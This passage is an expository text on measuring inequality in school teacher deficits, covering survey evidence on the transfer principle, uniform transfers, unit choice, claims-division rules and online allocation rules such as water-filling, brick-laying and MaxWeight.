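Only 17% of the first group and 10% of the second accepted every transfer they saw. Amiel and Cowell suggested that a much weaker principle might be a useful fallback, under which inequality must rise when the poorest person gives money to the richest.

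### The French experiment

Aymeric and Magdalou designed their 2021 experiment in France to test this pattern. They made ten separate one-unit transfers from each starting distribution of five incomes, one for each pair of people. Respondents could choose either distribution as the less unequal, or tick a middle box if they thought the two equivalent or could not decide. The first three columns of figures below cover the whole sample, and the last covers the 448 people who passed the checks.

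| Transfer | Less unequal | More unequal | Equivalent or undecided | Less unequal (448 people) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest to poorest | 45% | 17% | 38% | 67% |
| Someone else to poorest | 42% | 19% | 39% | 59% |
| Richest to someone else | 38% | 20% | 42% | 52% |
| Neither richest nor poorest involved | 32% | 22% | 46% | 39% |

*Three Essays on the Economic Theory of Justice* (Aymeric 2023), a doctoral thesis with an earlier version of the study, reports that over 60% rejected the kind of transfer in the last row, but that figure includes everyone who did not positively accept it. Respondents judged that the transfer had made things more unequal in only about a fifth of the answers. In its weak form, the principle behind Lorenz dominance requires only that a transfer never makes things worse. In the last row, 78% of the answers are compatible with that, which is still a poor result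 for a principle that economists usually treat as obvious.

The fitted scores measure how much inequality mattered to the people who passed the checks. In Donaldson and Weymark's family of rank weights, the parameter is the inspector's number of picks, and the Gini weights correspond to a value of 2. The median respondent's value was 2.2 by one fitting method and 2.0 by another. The middle half of respondents ranged from 1.3 to 6.3 by the first method and from 1.4 to 5.1 by the second. P = (5, 5, 1, 1) scores better than Q = (6, 2, 2, 2) when the number of picks exceeds about 4.1. So if these people judged vacancies as they judge incomes, the median respondent would choose Q, and more than a quarter would choose P.

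For additive scores, the median aversion on Atkinson's scale was 0.3 by one method and 0.7 by the other. In Aymeric's thesis, the median for rank weights had been well above the Gini value, so these estimates seem to depend a good deal on the fitting method.

### Uniform transfers

Alain Chateauneuf and Patrick Moyes proposed restrictions on transfers that address the complaint about the school left behind. For deficits, a transfer is uniform among the worse off if every school with a larger deficit than the recipient gets the same relief as the recipient. It is uniform among the better off if every school with a smaller deficit than the donor gives up as much as the donor. If the two best-staffed schools in P each give one teacher to a different one of the two worst-staffed schools, the result is (4, 4, 2, 2), and the change is uniform among both the worse off and the better off. Moving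 only one teacher gives R = (5, 4, 2, 1) and is not uniform among either group.

If only transfers that are uniform at both ends count as improvements, a simple test replaces the tail sums. For two sorted vectors with equal totals, the first ranks at least as high as the second exactly when no gap between its neighbouring deficits is larger than the corresponding gap in the second. Every uniform transfer narrows one or two gaps and leaves the rest unchanged. Conversely, the office can narrow any single gap by giving equal relief to every school on its worse side and taking equal amounts from every school on its better side.

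The new ranking is much weaker. P has gaps of 0, 4 and 0, and R has gaps of 1, 2 and 1, so R no longer ranks above P. The vector (5, 3, 2, 2) Lorenz-dominates both P and Q, but its gaps are 2, 1 and 0, so it now ranks above neither.

Requiring uniformity at only one end gives rankings between this one and Lorenz dominance. If the requirement applies to the better off, one adds up how far each school is behind every better-staffed school and compares the totals. If it applies to the worse off, one adds up how far each school is ahead of every worse-staffed school instead. Chateauneuf and Moyes (2004), in *Measuring Inequality Without the Pigou-Dalton Condition*, call the first comparison deprivation, the second satisfaction, and the comparison of gaps absolute differentials.

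*A Non-Welfarist Approach to Inequality Measurement* shows that if uniform transfers never worsen an additive score, ordinary transfers never worsen it either. Anyone who accepts uniform transfers but rejects ordinary ones therefore has to give up additive scores. To see why, suppose that half the schools lack a teachers each and the other half lack b. A uniform transfer moves the two shortages towards each other by the same amount. The sum of the schools' penalties never rises, whatever a and b are, only if the penalty function is convex, and with a convex function no transfer of any kind raises the sum.

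A score that weights deficits by rank can reject some transfers and still accept every transfer that is uniform among the worse off. With weights of 5, 1, 3 and 1, from the worst-off school to the best-off, the transfer from (6, 5, 2, 1) to (6, 4, 3, 1) raises the score from 42 to 44, which counts as worse. These weights still accept every transfer that is uniform among the worse off, because the average weight of the k worst-off schools is never below the weight of any school after them. A score accepts every transfer that is uniform at both ends if, for every k, the k worst-off of n schools have at least k/n of the total weight.

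Aymeric and Magdalou also estimated each respondent's weights without assuming a formula. The weights implied that about 76% of people would accept all transfers uniform at both ends. Between 57% and 64%, depending on the fitting method, would accept all transfers uniform among the poor, and between 23% and 55% would accept all those uniform among the rich. Only 10% by one method and 36% by the other would accept every transfer. These last two figures probably understate acceptance, because the estimates come from forty answers per person and a small error in one weight is enough to break the decreasing sequence that accepting every transfer requires.

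Uniformity is also awkward when the units are whole teachers. In the seven-school example from the teacher-transfer model, (5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4) Lorenz-dominates every other feasible plan, including (5, 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3). Moving from the second plan to the first helps one of three equally short schools and does nothing for the other two, so the change is not uniform among the worse off. The uniformity standard therefore leaves the two plans unranked, and a best option is no longer guaranteed. An office that followed the standard could never send a single teacher to one of several schools tied for the largest shortage, even though leaving them all as they are helps nobody.

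### What the surveys can show

Defenders of the transfer principle reply that such questionnaires test wording and quick intuition. The Polish replication in *Measurement of income inequality re-examined* supports this reply. Of its 132 students, 38% accepted the transfer when it was presented in numbers and 55% when it was presented in words, but only 23% accepted it both times. If the two answers were unrelated, one would expect about 21% to do so.

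Interviews with some of the students suggest why. Most had not noticed that the numerical question involved a transfer. Many liked the first distribution, (1, 4, 7, 10, 13), because its steps are all equal, and thought the second spoiled the pattern. When they read about transfers in words, they imagined a rich person giving to a poor one. One student thought the principle "seems fair, except in the case here". Some marked "the same" when they meant they did not know.

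The French answers support the explanation about equal steps. Among people who passed the checks, acceptance of transfers in the middle was 32% when the starting distribution was (2, 6, 10, 14, 18), and between 41% and 43% for the other four distributions, which have unequal steps. However, the distribution with equal steps always came first, so some of the difference may be due to practice.

Some respondents also had trouble understanding the questions. Four check questions asked people to compare an unequal distribution with one in which everyone had 10, and a fifth of the sample got all four wrong. Even among those who got all four right, the share who accepted a transfer from the richest to the poorest rose with education, from 46% to 71%.

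Confusion can explain low acceptance, but it does not easily explain the order of the rows in the French table. People who answer at random would accept all transfers equally often. Yet among those who passed the checks, the order was the same for all five starting distributions, and it was similar in the student surveys. In the Polish interviews, when the interviewer pointed out the conflict in their answers, some students rather reluctantly changed their numerical answer, and others, just as reluctantly, withdrew their support for the principle. The interviews therefore do not show that people accept the principle once they understand it.

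A better reply is that the French respondents judged which distribution was less unequal, whereas an office has to judge which plan is better. Someone may think that helping the school lacking 5 leaves overall inequality about the same and still want the office to do it. If that person ticked the middle box in the French experiment, the answer would not show which plan they prefer.

The critics also lack a rival principle that everyone accepts. One alternative is to measure polarisation, or how far a population splits into separate camps. For example, two transfers turn deficits of (7, 5, 3, 1) into (6, 6, 2, 2), which is more equal by the Lorenz criterion but leaves two distinct groups of schools. *On the Measurement of Polarisation* (2007) reports that questionnaire respondents did not widely accept the axioms that distinguish polarisation from inequality. Defenders of the transfer principle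 cannot appeal to its founders either. Amiel and Cowell (1996), in *Distributional Orderings and the Transfer Principle*, argue that Pigou and Dalton left several versions of the principle open and that modern theory has concentrated on just one.

### Crops and malaria

People may judge inequality in other things differently from inequality in incomes. Amiel and Cowell (2001), in *Risk and inequality perceptions*, found that both the context and the level of incomes influence how people rank distributions. Tarroux (2012), in *Appraising two-Dimensional Inequality*, went beyond income and asked 359 economics students at Rennes about four villages that differed in their crops per villager and in the share of people with malaria. The students acted as outside observers and chose the situation that was better from a collective viewpoint.

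One transfer changed the villages' crops from (5, 11, 16, 20) to (5, 13, 14, 20). It involved neither the poorest nor the richest village, and the donor had slightly more malaria than the recipient, but 56% of respondents still thought it an improvement. When the donor and recipient had the same malaria rate, 69% accepted one transfer and 74% another, although in both cases the village with the fewest crops received nothing.

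These rates are higher than the French ones for similar transfers of income. The amounts were larger and the participants were students, so one cannot attribute the difference to the question alone, but the difference is consistent with people approving of some transfers that they do not think reduce inequality.

How much the complaint about being left behind matters probably depends on what is missing. If pupils from all four schools compete for the same university places, a gain at the second-worst school can hurt pupils at the worst. If vaccine doses are missing, an extra dose at a neighbouring clinic harms no one at the worst-supplied clinic and may even protect people there. The French findings therefore count for more when pupils compete for places than when clinics lack doses.

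### Changing the units

Even people who accept that every transfer makes things fairer can disagree about which numbers to compare. Suppose a small school needs 10 teachers and a large one needs 50. Plan A leaves the small school short by 4 and the large one by 6, while plan B leaves them short by 2 and 8. If we count teachers, A dominates B, because the tail sums are 6 and 10 for A and 8 and 10 for B. If we instead use percentages of the number each school needs, the shortfalls are 40% and 12% under A and 20% and 16% under B. The tail sums are then 40 and 52 for A and 20 and 36 for B, so B dominates A.

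B is still more equal than A in percentage terms when the schools are weighted by size, so the reversal does not depend on giving the small school as much weight as the large one. If the large school gets five entries in the list, one for every ten posts, A becomes (40, 12, 12, 12, 12, 12) and B becomes (20, 16, 16, 16, 16, 16). Both add up to 100, and every earlier tail sum is smaller for B.

The choice of units is even more arbitrary when the quantities are of different kinds. Suppose one plan leaves a district short of 4 teachers and 400 textbooks, and another leaves it short of 2 teachers and 600 textbooks. If the office counts textbooks in units of 100, the vectors, with the larger deficit first, are (4, 4) and (6, 2), and the first plan dominates. If it counts them in units of 200, the vectors are (4, 2) and (3, 2), and the second plan dominates.

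A change of units can overturn almost any Lorenz verdict. If plan x leaves a larger deficit than plan y in even one quantity, the office can measure that quantity in units so small that x's deficit in it becomes the largest entry in either vector. Then x has the larger worst deficit and cannot dominate. So x dominates y under every choice of units only if it is at least as good as y for each quantity separately, and then the Lorenz comparison is unnecessary. The comparison adds something only after a prior judgement that a unit of deficit in one quantity matters as much as a unit in another. Convex penalties, rank weights and the worst-first rule all need the same judgement.

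Public opinion does not settle whether ratios or differences should count. Amiel and Cowell's students compared incomes of (5, 8, 10) with the doubled incomes (10, 16, 20), and also with (10, 13, 15), which adds five to each original income. 37% answered as if only ratios mattered and 17% as if only differences did. In Poland the figures were 16% and 26%, and another 24% thought inequality was unchanged in both comparisons, which would make (10, 16, 20) and (10, 13, 15) equally unequal. When the interviewer asked people who gave this last answer to rank all three distributions, most gave each a different level of inequality.

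### Unequal needs

An office that thinks a vacancy does more harm at one school than at another can give that school extra weight. With an additive score, "double weight" is ambiguous, because the office could double either the school's penalty or its deficit. Suppose two schools must share nine vacancies, the penalty is the square of each school's deficit, and the first school's need is twice as great. If the office doubles the first school's penalty, any given deficit counts as twice as harmful there, and the best split is 3 vacancies at the first school and 6 at the second. If it doubles the first school's deficit before squaring, three vacancies there count as much as six at the second school. This quadruples the first school's penalty, and the best split becomes 1.8 and 7.2.

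The office can also respect needs without assigning them numbers, by accepting a transfer only if the school that gains a teacher has both the larger deficit and at least as much need as the school that loses one. Tarroux tested a principle of this kind by moving crops from a village with more crops to one that had fewer and was also less healthy. Of the students, 69% and 74% approved of two such transfers, while 56% and 59% approved of the two transfers to a village with less malaria than the donor. Most students were apparently willing to equalize crops alone, but more approved when the receiving village was also less healthy.

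Tarroux cites a theorem by Nicolas Gravel and Moyes that gives this principle a test much like the hinge sums. Each village is assigned a poverty line for crops, never lower for a sicker village than for a healthier one, and the test adds up the crops needed to bring every village up to its line. One distribution is better than another with the same totals if this sum is no larger for every such choice of lines. For schools, the office would add up the vacancies above each school's threshold, which is never higher for a needier school. This test leaves more pairs of distributions unranked, because it no longer determines whether a transfer to a school with a larger deficit but less need is an improvement.

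### Claims of 50 and 100

Choosing what to equalize is hardest to avoid in a claims problem, where the claims add up to more than there is to divide. If two people claim 50 and 100 and the estate is 100, they must lose 50 between them. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* compares several ways to divide the estate.

| Rule | Awards | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Equal awards | (50, 50) | (0, 50) |
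| Baseline of 25, then proportional | (37.5, 62.5) | (12.5, 37.5) |
| Proportional | (33.3, 66.7) | (16.7, 33.3) |
| Equal losses | (25, 75) | (25, 25) |

The first rule in the table makes awards as equal as possible without giving anyone more than they claimed, and the last makes losses as equal as possible without giving anyone a negative award. Each rule Lorenz-dominates every rule below it when we compare awards, and the ranking reverses when we compare losses.

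The same reversal occurs between any two divisions in which a person with a larger claim gets at least as large an award and bears at least as large a loss. In such divisions, the k smallest claimants have both the k smallest awards and the k smallest losses. Their awards and losses add up to their claims, which are fixed, so a division that raises their total award lowers their total loss by the same amount. More equal awards therefore mean less equal losses. Among these divisions, equal awards come first and equal losses last in the Lorenz ranking of awards, and the order reverses in the ranking of losses.

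An office that applies Lorenz dominance to deficits has already chosen to equalize losses, because deficits are losses. If two schools need 50 and 100 teachers and only 100 are available, the office will give them 25 and 75, so that each is 25 short. The first school then has half the teachers it needs, and the second has three quarters.

Whether that is fair depends on what the claims represent. If they measure need, there is a case for favouring the larger one, especially when resources are very scarce. With an estate of only 40, the equal-losses rule gives everything to the person who claims 100. *Integrating Proportionality and Egalitarianism in Claims Problems* compares this to medical triage, in which a patient with a life-threatening injury is treated before one with a mild condition.

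If people choose their own claims, equal losses reward exaggeration. Suppose the larger claimant asks for 110 instead of 100. Under equal losses, that person's award rises from 75 to 80, and the other person's falls by 5. The larger claimant's award rises by only about 2 under the proportional rule and stays at 50 under equal awards. Targets set by law, like the student–teacher ratios in India, are less open to exaggeration than targets that each school sets for itself.

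But equal awards let claimants gain in a different way, by rearranging their claims among themselves. Suppose three people claim 10, 50 and 70 from an estate of 100. The rule gives them 10, 45 and 45. If the first and third rearrange their claims as 40 and 40, everyone gets 33.3, and the pair's combined award rises from 55 to 66.7. Under the proportional rule they would gain nothing, because their combined claim is still 80.

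The rule in the second row of the table belongs to a family meant to combine the merits of equal and proportional awards. Each person first receives a baseline L, or their whole claim if it is smaller, and the rest of the estate is divided in proportion to the remaining claims. With L = 25, each of the two claimants first gets 25. Their remaining claims are 25 and 75, so they receive another 12.5 and 37.5 from the 50 that is left. A baseline of 0 gives the proportional rule, and a baseline of 50 gives equal awards.

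Each rule in the family makes a person's loss proportional to the part of their claim above L. Raising L therefore shifts losses towards people with larger claims and makes the awards more equal in the Lorenz sense. With claims of 10, 50 and 70, for example, the awards are (7.7, 38.5, 53.8) at L = 0, (10, 38.75, 51.25) at L = 20 and (10, 45, 45) at L = 45.

For any given L, this is the only rule under which everyone gets at least L or their whole claim, and no group with claims above L can change its combined award by rearranging claims among its members, provided that all of their claims stay at or above L. A mirror-image family applies the baseline to losses instead, making awards proportional to the part of each claim above L. In the two-person problem, these rules run from the proportional division at L = 0 to equal losses at L = 25. Together, the two families cover every division from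 (50, 50) to (25, 75), so the parties can still disagree about L.

Institutions often guarantee everyone a minimum and divide the rest by another rule. English Premier League clubs, for example, divide broadcasting revenue partly equally and partly by results. The paper also suggests this method for the world's remaining carbon budget, with countries' projected emissions as the claims. The problem of symmetry arises again here, because a minimum for each country would guarantee India no more than it guarantees a country with a hundredth of its population, so long as the smaller country claimed that much. Negotiators would have to decide whether the entries in the list are countries or people before they could say which division was more equal.

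## Dividing resources that arrive one at a time

Up to now, the office has known every teacher and vacancy before choosing. Suppose instead that supply teachers become available one at a time during the year. Each is willing to work at only some schools, and the office must assign their time immediately, without knowing who will come next. It may divide a teacher's week among several schools.

When resources arrive one at a time, the final deficits also depend on arrivals that nobody can foresee. Banerjee, Deo-Campo Vuong and Kleinberg (2026) prove in *Water-Filling is Universally Minimax Optimal* that if the office judges rules by their worst case, one simple rule, water-filling, is best for a very broad class of fairness scores at once, so the office can choose a rule without settling which of those scores is right.

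### A game against an adversary

The proof treats the problem as a game in which the office commits to a rule and an adversary who knows the rule chooses a sequence of arrivals. Each arrival consists of an amount of a divisible resource and a list of eligible recipients. The office must hand out the whole amount immediately and cannot take any of it back. All recipients start from zero, and a score g measures how unequal their final totals are, and lower is better.

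If every arrival is open to the same single recipient, any rule ends with very unequal totals. The game therefore compares a rule with the best division that someone who knew the whole sequence could have made:

α-regret = g(totals under the rule) − α · g(best totals in hindsight).

When α = 1, α-regret is ordinary regret. The competitive ratio is the smallest α for which the adversary cannot make the α-regret positive, so a ratio of 2 means the rule's score is never more than twice the best score possible in hindsight. A rule is minimax optimal if no other rule has a smaller worst-case regret.

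The best totals in hindsight do not depend on the score. A group of recipients can receive all of an arrival if any member is eligible, and none of it otherwise. Summed over the sequence, these limits cap each group's total much as in the teacher-transfer model, so one division Lorenz-dominates all the others. Everyone who accepts the transfer principle therefore measures regret against the same division.

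### Water-filling

Water-filling divides each arrival among the eligible recipients with the lowest totals, raising those totals together until the amount runs out. Suppose A and B are both eligible for the first unit, but only B is eligible for the second. Water-filling splits the first unit equally and ends at (0.5, 1.5), while the best division in hindsight is (1, 1).

Giving the whole first unit to A would have led to (1, 1), but an adversary facing that rule would have opened the next unit only to A, making the totals (2, 0). If A gets a share s of the first unit, the adversary can open the next unit only to whoever has more, which makes the larger total 1 + max(s, 1 − s). This is smallest when s is one half. With two recipients and a fixed total, the vector with the smaller maximum always Lorenz-dominates, so the equal split has the best worst case under every score that respects transfers.

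Banerjee and colleagues also give a longer example with four recipients, A to D.

| Arrival | Open to | Totals under water-filling | Totals in the best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | B, D | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 |
| 5 units | A, B, C | 2, 2, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1, 1 |
| 2 units | C | 2, 2, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 3, 1 |
| 1 unit | B, D | 2, 2, 4, 2 | 3, 3, 3, 1 |
| 2 units | C, D | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |

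Water-filling goes wrong at the second arrival, when it gives A and C equal amounts. Nobody could have known then that A would never be eligible again and that C would be eligible twice more.

### Why no other rule has a better worst case

For any rival rule and any sequence of arrivals, the theorem guarantees a second sequence with the same number of recipients, the same number of arrivals and the same total amount. On the second sequence, the rival's totals are at least as unequal as water-filling's were on the first, and the best division in hindsight is at least as equal as it was before. The rival's regret on the second sequence is therefore at least as large as water-filling's on the first, whatever the value of α and whichever Schur-convex score the office uses, so no deterministic rival has a better worst case.

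This covers sums of convex penalties and all decreasing rank weights. Because the theorem compares the totals themselves, it also applies to the worst-first ranking, which needs no numerical score. Earlier work had mostly justified water-filling for one objective at a time, often only in the limit of many recipients. The new result holds for every fixed number of recipients and arrivals. Having these numbers, the total amount or the score in advance does not improve a competing method's worst case, and water-filling uses none of them.

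The first step of the proof is to show that the hardest sequences are nested, meaning that the set of eligible recipients only shrinks. Any sequence can be made nested without improving water-filling's performance. In the four-recipient example, the adversary first removes eligibility that water-filling did not use, which is B's for the fourth arrival and C's for the last. Next, the adversary reorders the arrivals by the level each one raised its recipients to, which leaves the final totals unchanged. Finally, the adversary opens each arrival to everyone eligible for any later one.

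The resulting sequence has eight units open to all four recipients, then two open to C and D, then two open only to C. Water-filling now ends at (2, 2, 5, 3), which is less equal than (2, 2, 4, 4), although (3, 3, 3, 3) is still possible in hindsight. The pruning and reordering are necessary. If the last arrival in the original sequence had been open to everyone, widening the lists alone would have opened every arrival to everyone, and water-filling would have produced perfect equality.

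The other half of the proof shows how the adversary punishes a departure from water-filling. In a nested sequence, the adversary only has to decide who loses eligibility at each stage, and the most damaging choice is whoever has received the least. Suppose the office has handed out Q units so far and the k − 1 recipients already excluded hold S between them. The next one to be excluded has the least of the remaining n − k + 1, and so has at most their average, (Q − S)/(n − k + 1). Together, the k excluded recipients then hold at most

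(Q + (n − k)S)/(n − k + 1).

Water-filling reaches this limit exactly, because it keeps everyone who is still eligible at the same total. The limit also rises with S, so a rule that gives the early losers less than water-filling does can never make up the difference. For every k, the k poorest recipients end up with no more than they would under water-filling. The adversary has only swapped the recipients' roles, so the best division in hindsight is the same except for which recipient gets which amount.

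### The size of the worst case

Banerjee and colleagues also identify the worst sequences exactly. These have as many arrivals as recipients, and each arrival is at least as large as the one before. The first is open to everyone, and each later one excludes one more recipient. With four recipients and one unit per arrival, water-filling gives the recipients about 0.25, 0.58, 1.08 and 2.08 units, although everyone could have had one unit.

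The competitive ratio depends on what the office measures. For the last three measures in the table, larger values are better, so the ratio is the fraction of the best hindsight value that water-filling is guaranteed to reach.

| Measure | Competitive ratio | 4 recipients | 100 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n | 2.08 | 5.19 |
| Smallest total | 1/n | 0.25 | 0.01 |
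| Geometric mean of the totals | (n!)^(−1/n) | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| Units received, up to a fixed cap per recipient | falls towards 1 − 1/e | 0.71 | 0.64 |

A minimax-optimal rule can therefore have a poor guarantee. With 100 recipients, the worst-off person may get one hundredth of what they would have received with hindsight, and no rule can guarantee more. The choice of score greatly affects how reassuring the guarantee looks, but not which rule the office should use.

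These sequences are plausible. If most supply teachers will work anywhere in September, but those who become available later accept only the popular schools, the lists shrink in much the same way and the popular schools end up with the most help.

### Randomised rules

The office might toss a coin to make its allocations harder for the adversary to predict. Whether this helps depends on what the adversary can see. An oblivious adversary knows the rule but fixes the whole sequence before any coin toss, while an adaptive adversary sees each allocation before choosing the next arrival.

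Suppose the office's only goal is to keep two schools open, and each needs more than half a unit. In the two-recipient case above, water-filling fails because it gives A exactly half a unit. Banerjee and colleagues describe a rule that picks one school at random as the favourite. The favourite gets everything open to both schools until its total reaches three quarters of a unit, and the other school gets the rest. If A is the favourite, the totals are (0.75, 1.25) and both schools stay open, but if B is the favourite, they are (0.25, 1.75) and A closes. Against an oblivious adversary, the rule succeeds with probability at least one half whenever success is possible in hindsight. An adaptive adversary can wait to see which school is the favourite and then open the next unit only to that school.

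Water-filling is minimax optimal against adaptive adversaries for all Schur-convex scores, even among randomised rules. The theorem also requires the score to be symmetric and convex when the adversary is oblivious. The expected value of a convex score is never lower than its value at the average totals, so random variation around the average cannot help. Convex penalties and decreasing rank weights meet this extra requirement, so it matters mainly for all-or-nothing goals like keeping both schools open.

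### Brick-laying for whole teachers

Water-filling works only if the office can split each teacher's time. Deo-Campo Vuong (2026), in *Optimal Online Equitable Allocation with Indivisible Resources*, proves a similar theorem for resources that come in whole units. The rule, brick-laying, chooses at each step the feasible allocation with the smallest sum of squared totals. When a single teacher arrives, the rule sends the teacher to an eligible school that has received the fewest teachers so far.

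Several teachers can also arrive together, each with a different list of schools. The theorem allows a batch to have any whole-number limits on groups, like those in the teacher-transfer model. Every batch then has an allocation that makes the running totals Lorenz-dominant, which can be found by minimizing the sum of squares.

In one example, five items arrive in two batches for three recipients. After the first batch, brick-laying ranks (2, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 0) equally. The best use of the second batch is then to give one item each to the first and third recipients. The final allocation is (3, 1, 1) if the office chose (2, 1, 0) earlier, and (2, 2, 1), the best result in hindsight, if it chose (1, 2, 0). The office could not have known from the first batch which way to break the tie.

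Deo-Campo Vuong calls the property behind both theorems majorization minimax optimality. A deterministic rule has it if, for every rival rule and every strategy of an adaptive adversary, there is another strategy that leaves the rival with totals at least as unequal as the rule's under the first strategy, and allows a hindsight division at least as equal as the first strategy does. The definition doesn't involve a score, so one proof covers every Schur-convex score.

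The proof for whole units also reduces every problem to a nested sequence, but it counts recipients instead of comparing levels. In the outcome (3, 1, 1), three recipients have at least one item, one has at least two and one has at least three. The adversary can reproduce this outcome with four single items open to everyone, followed by a fifth open only to the recipient who already has two. With hindsight, the same five items could have been divided (2, 2, 1). Complicated batches therefore give the adversary no more power than single items with shrinking lists of eligible recipients.

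Randomisation matters more when units cannot be split. Suppose one teacher can go to either of two schools and the next can go to only one of them. If the office breaks ties predictably, an oblivious adversary can force totals of (2, 0), which have a sum of squares of 4. The best allocation in hindsight is (1, 1), with a sum of 2. If the office tosses a coin, each outcome is equally likely, so the expected sum of squares is 3. The coin helps even though the score is convex, because the office cannot split the teacher to get the average of the two outcomes. Deo-Campo Vuong's theorem therefore does not compare brick-laying with randomised rules that face an oblivious adversary.

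Both theorems also require that resources can be exchanged one for one between recipients. If an hour of teaching fills more of the gap at one school than at another, there may be no dominant division in hindsight, and different scores would then measure regret against different divisions. Banerjee and colleagues note that guarantees are weaker in work on scheduling with more complex constraints. For example, *Improved Online Load Balancing in the Two-Norm* (2025) studies a rule that places each job where it increases the overall objective least. It proves that the final value of that objective is at most 3 + 2√2, or about 5.83, times the lowest possible, which does not rule out a better rule.

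### From amounts received to deficits

A school that lacks D teachers and receives x of them ends up lacking D − x. If all schools start with the same deficit, the gaps between their final deficits are the same as the gaps between the amounts they received. So one list of deficits is more equal than another exactly when the corresponding list of amounts is, and the regret guarantees carry over to deficits. They still hold if the office counts a surplus as a deficit of zero, because an increasing convex penalty on max(D − x, 0) is a convex function of x.

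Competitive ratios do not carry over to deficits as easily. Suppose each of the two schools starts out lacking ten teachers. Water-filling leaves a largest deficit of 9.5 when 9 was possible, a ratio of about 1.06. If each school starts out lacking one teacher, the figures are 0.5 and 0, so the ratio is not finite. The regret, which is the difference between the two figures, is 0.5 in both cases, so it is the better measure for deficits.

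The theorem makes the strong assumption that starting deficits are equal, and it does not extend to unequal ones. Suppose school A lacks 3 teachers and school B lacks 2. The first teacher to arrive can work at either school, but the second can work at only one of them. The office wants to keep the largest deficit small.

| Use of the first unit | Largest deficit if the next is only for A (best possible 1.5) | Largest deficit if the next is only for B (best possible 2) | Worst regret |
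|---|---|---|---|
| All to A (water-filling) | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B | 1.75 | 2.25 | 0.25 |

Filling the largest deficit first has twice the worst-case regret of a rule that holds back a little for B. The gap stays the same if the adversary can split the two units unevenly between the arrivals, as the theorem allows. The proof fails because the adversary's method requires swapping the recipients without changing the best division in hindsight. Here, that division leaves deficits of (1.5, 1.5) if B cannot receive any of the next arrival and (2, 1) if A cannot.

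Part of the guarantee still holds. The office can treat the problem as if both schools began with a deficit of 3 and B had already received one unit that only B could use. The theorem covers sequences that begin this way, so water-filling's regret cannot exceed its worst case for three units and two equal schools, which is 0.75. But an office that knows the sequence begins this way may be able to do better than water-filling. The same may be true of an office that divides each deficit by the school's size, because the schools are then no longer interchangeable.

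### When arrivals are random

An office with several years of records has some idea of who will apply, so assuming an adversary is too pessimistic. Suppose schools A and B each lack two teachers and one unit is open to both. The next unit will be open only to B with probability 0.6 and only to A with probability 0.4. To minimize the expected largest deficit, the office should give the whole first unit to A, which makes the expectation 1.4, compared with 1.5 under water-filling. To minimize the expected sum of squared deficits, it should give A only 0.6 of the unit. The best division therefore depends on the score again once the office uses probabilities instead of the worst case.

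Computer scientists model random arrivals as balls placed into bins. If each of n balls goes into one of n bins at random, the fullest bin holds on the order of log n / log log n balls. In 1994, Azar, Broder, Karlin and Upfal showed that this falls to the order of log log n if each ball goes into the emptier of two randomly chosen bins. This greedy rule is the single-item version of brick-laying.

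In *Online Graph Balancing and the Power of Two Choices*, Bansal, Prabhu and colleagues (2026) study the case where only some pairs of bins can come up together. When an adversary chooses the arrivals, the greedy rule's largest load is within a factor of order log n of the best possible in hindsight, and no rule improves on that order. When arrivals are random, greedy is also as good as possible, up to a constant factor, if every bin belongs to the same number of pairs. But they construct a mildly irregular case in which greedy's fullest bin holds on the order of log n / log log n balls, while the best division in hindsight puts at most on the order of log log n balls in any bin.

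Their alternative, Threshold-Greedy, stays within a factor of order log log n of the best result in hindsight for every possible set of pairs. The planner knows the list of pairs in advance, so Threshold-Greedy sorts them into groups by how lopsided their connections are and sets thresholds that limit how much the groups interfere with one another. Water-filling doesn't use such information, which helps against an adversary but is a disadvantage when the information is reliable.

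Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Balls into Bins*, report a result that seems more favourable to greedy. Balls arrive at random times, each pair of bins has its own arrival rate, and the guarantee may depend only on the arrival rates at each bin. If the rates have a common upper limit, greedy has the best possible guarantee of this kind for every convex and every concave function at once, summed over all bins. The limit on how good such a guarantee can be comes from the simplest case, in which two bins share all the balls. This result does not contradict Bansal and colleagues, who compare greedy with the best division for each particular set of pairs.

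One example adds up the waiting times of jobs that queue at machines, where a machine with L jobs adds (L² + L)/2 to the total. With an average of one job per machine, the total waiting time per machine is 1.5 under random assignment and at most about 1.31 under greedy assignment.

The guarantee applies to the sum, not to each bin. Suppose one central bin is paired with each of many outer bins, and each pair receives two balls on average. Random assignment would give each outer bin one ball on average, but greedy gives it nearly two because the central bin is almost always fuller. This leaves each outer bin worse off, but someone who wants to spread the load would have little reason to object, because random assignment would put about half of all the balls in the central bin.

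Huang and colleagues also offer a rule for planners who want a guarantee for each bin. The rule is to pick one of the two bins at random. If that bin has never been picked before, the ball goes there, and otherwise it goes in the other bin. In the queueing example, the expected cost at each machine is then at most about 1.36, slightly above the average under the greedy rule.

These rules assume that the office knows the current totals, which real records may not show. Los and Sauerwald (2023), in *Balanced Allocations with the Choice of Noise*, let an adversary decide the comparison whenever two bins differ by no more than g balls. For any fixed g, the gap between the fullest bin and the average stays of order log log n, however many balls arrive. The gap is larger, of order log n / log log n, if the office updates its totals only after every n balls.

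## Deficits that keep growing: queues, regrets and learned policies

The supply teachers in the last section worked through a fixed stock of vacancies. In many problems new deficits keep arriving, so there is no final vector to judge. Patients join waiting lists every day, and data packets reach a router every millisecond. The aim is then to keep every deficit bounded, or at least to make the average shortfall per period approach zero.

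A planner can make this kind of endless choice by always picking the action that lowers a potential most. The potential's shape now affects both whether the deficits stay under control and how evenly they are spread.

### The MaxWeight rule

Suppose a clinic has two waiting lists, with 6 and 2 patients. In one session the doctor can see either one patient from the first list or two from the second. The first choice leaves (5, 2), with tail sums 5 and 7, and the second leaves (6, 0), with tail sums 6 and 6, so Lorenz dominance does not rank them. The first choice is better by sum of squares, with 29 against 36.

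The MaxWeight rule makes the same choice with less arithmetic. It multiplies each list's length by the number of patients the session would remove and selects the larger product, which here is 6 × 1 rather than 2 × 2. The engineers Tassiulas and Ephremides introduced the rule in 1992 for packet radio networks.

Neely (2011), in *Notes on Backpressure Routing*, derives it from the sum of squares. Let Qᵢ be the backlog of queue i, aᵢ the new arrivals in one period and bᵢ the service on offer. The next backlog is max(Qᵢ − bᵢ, 0) + aᵢ, and its square is at most

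Qᵢ² + aᵢ² + bᵢ² + 2Qᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ).

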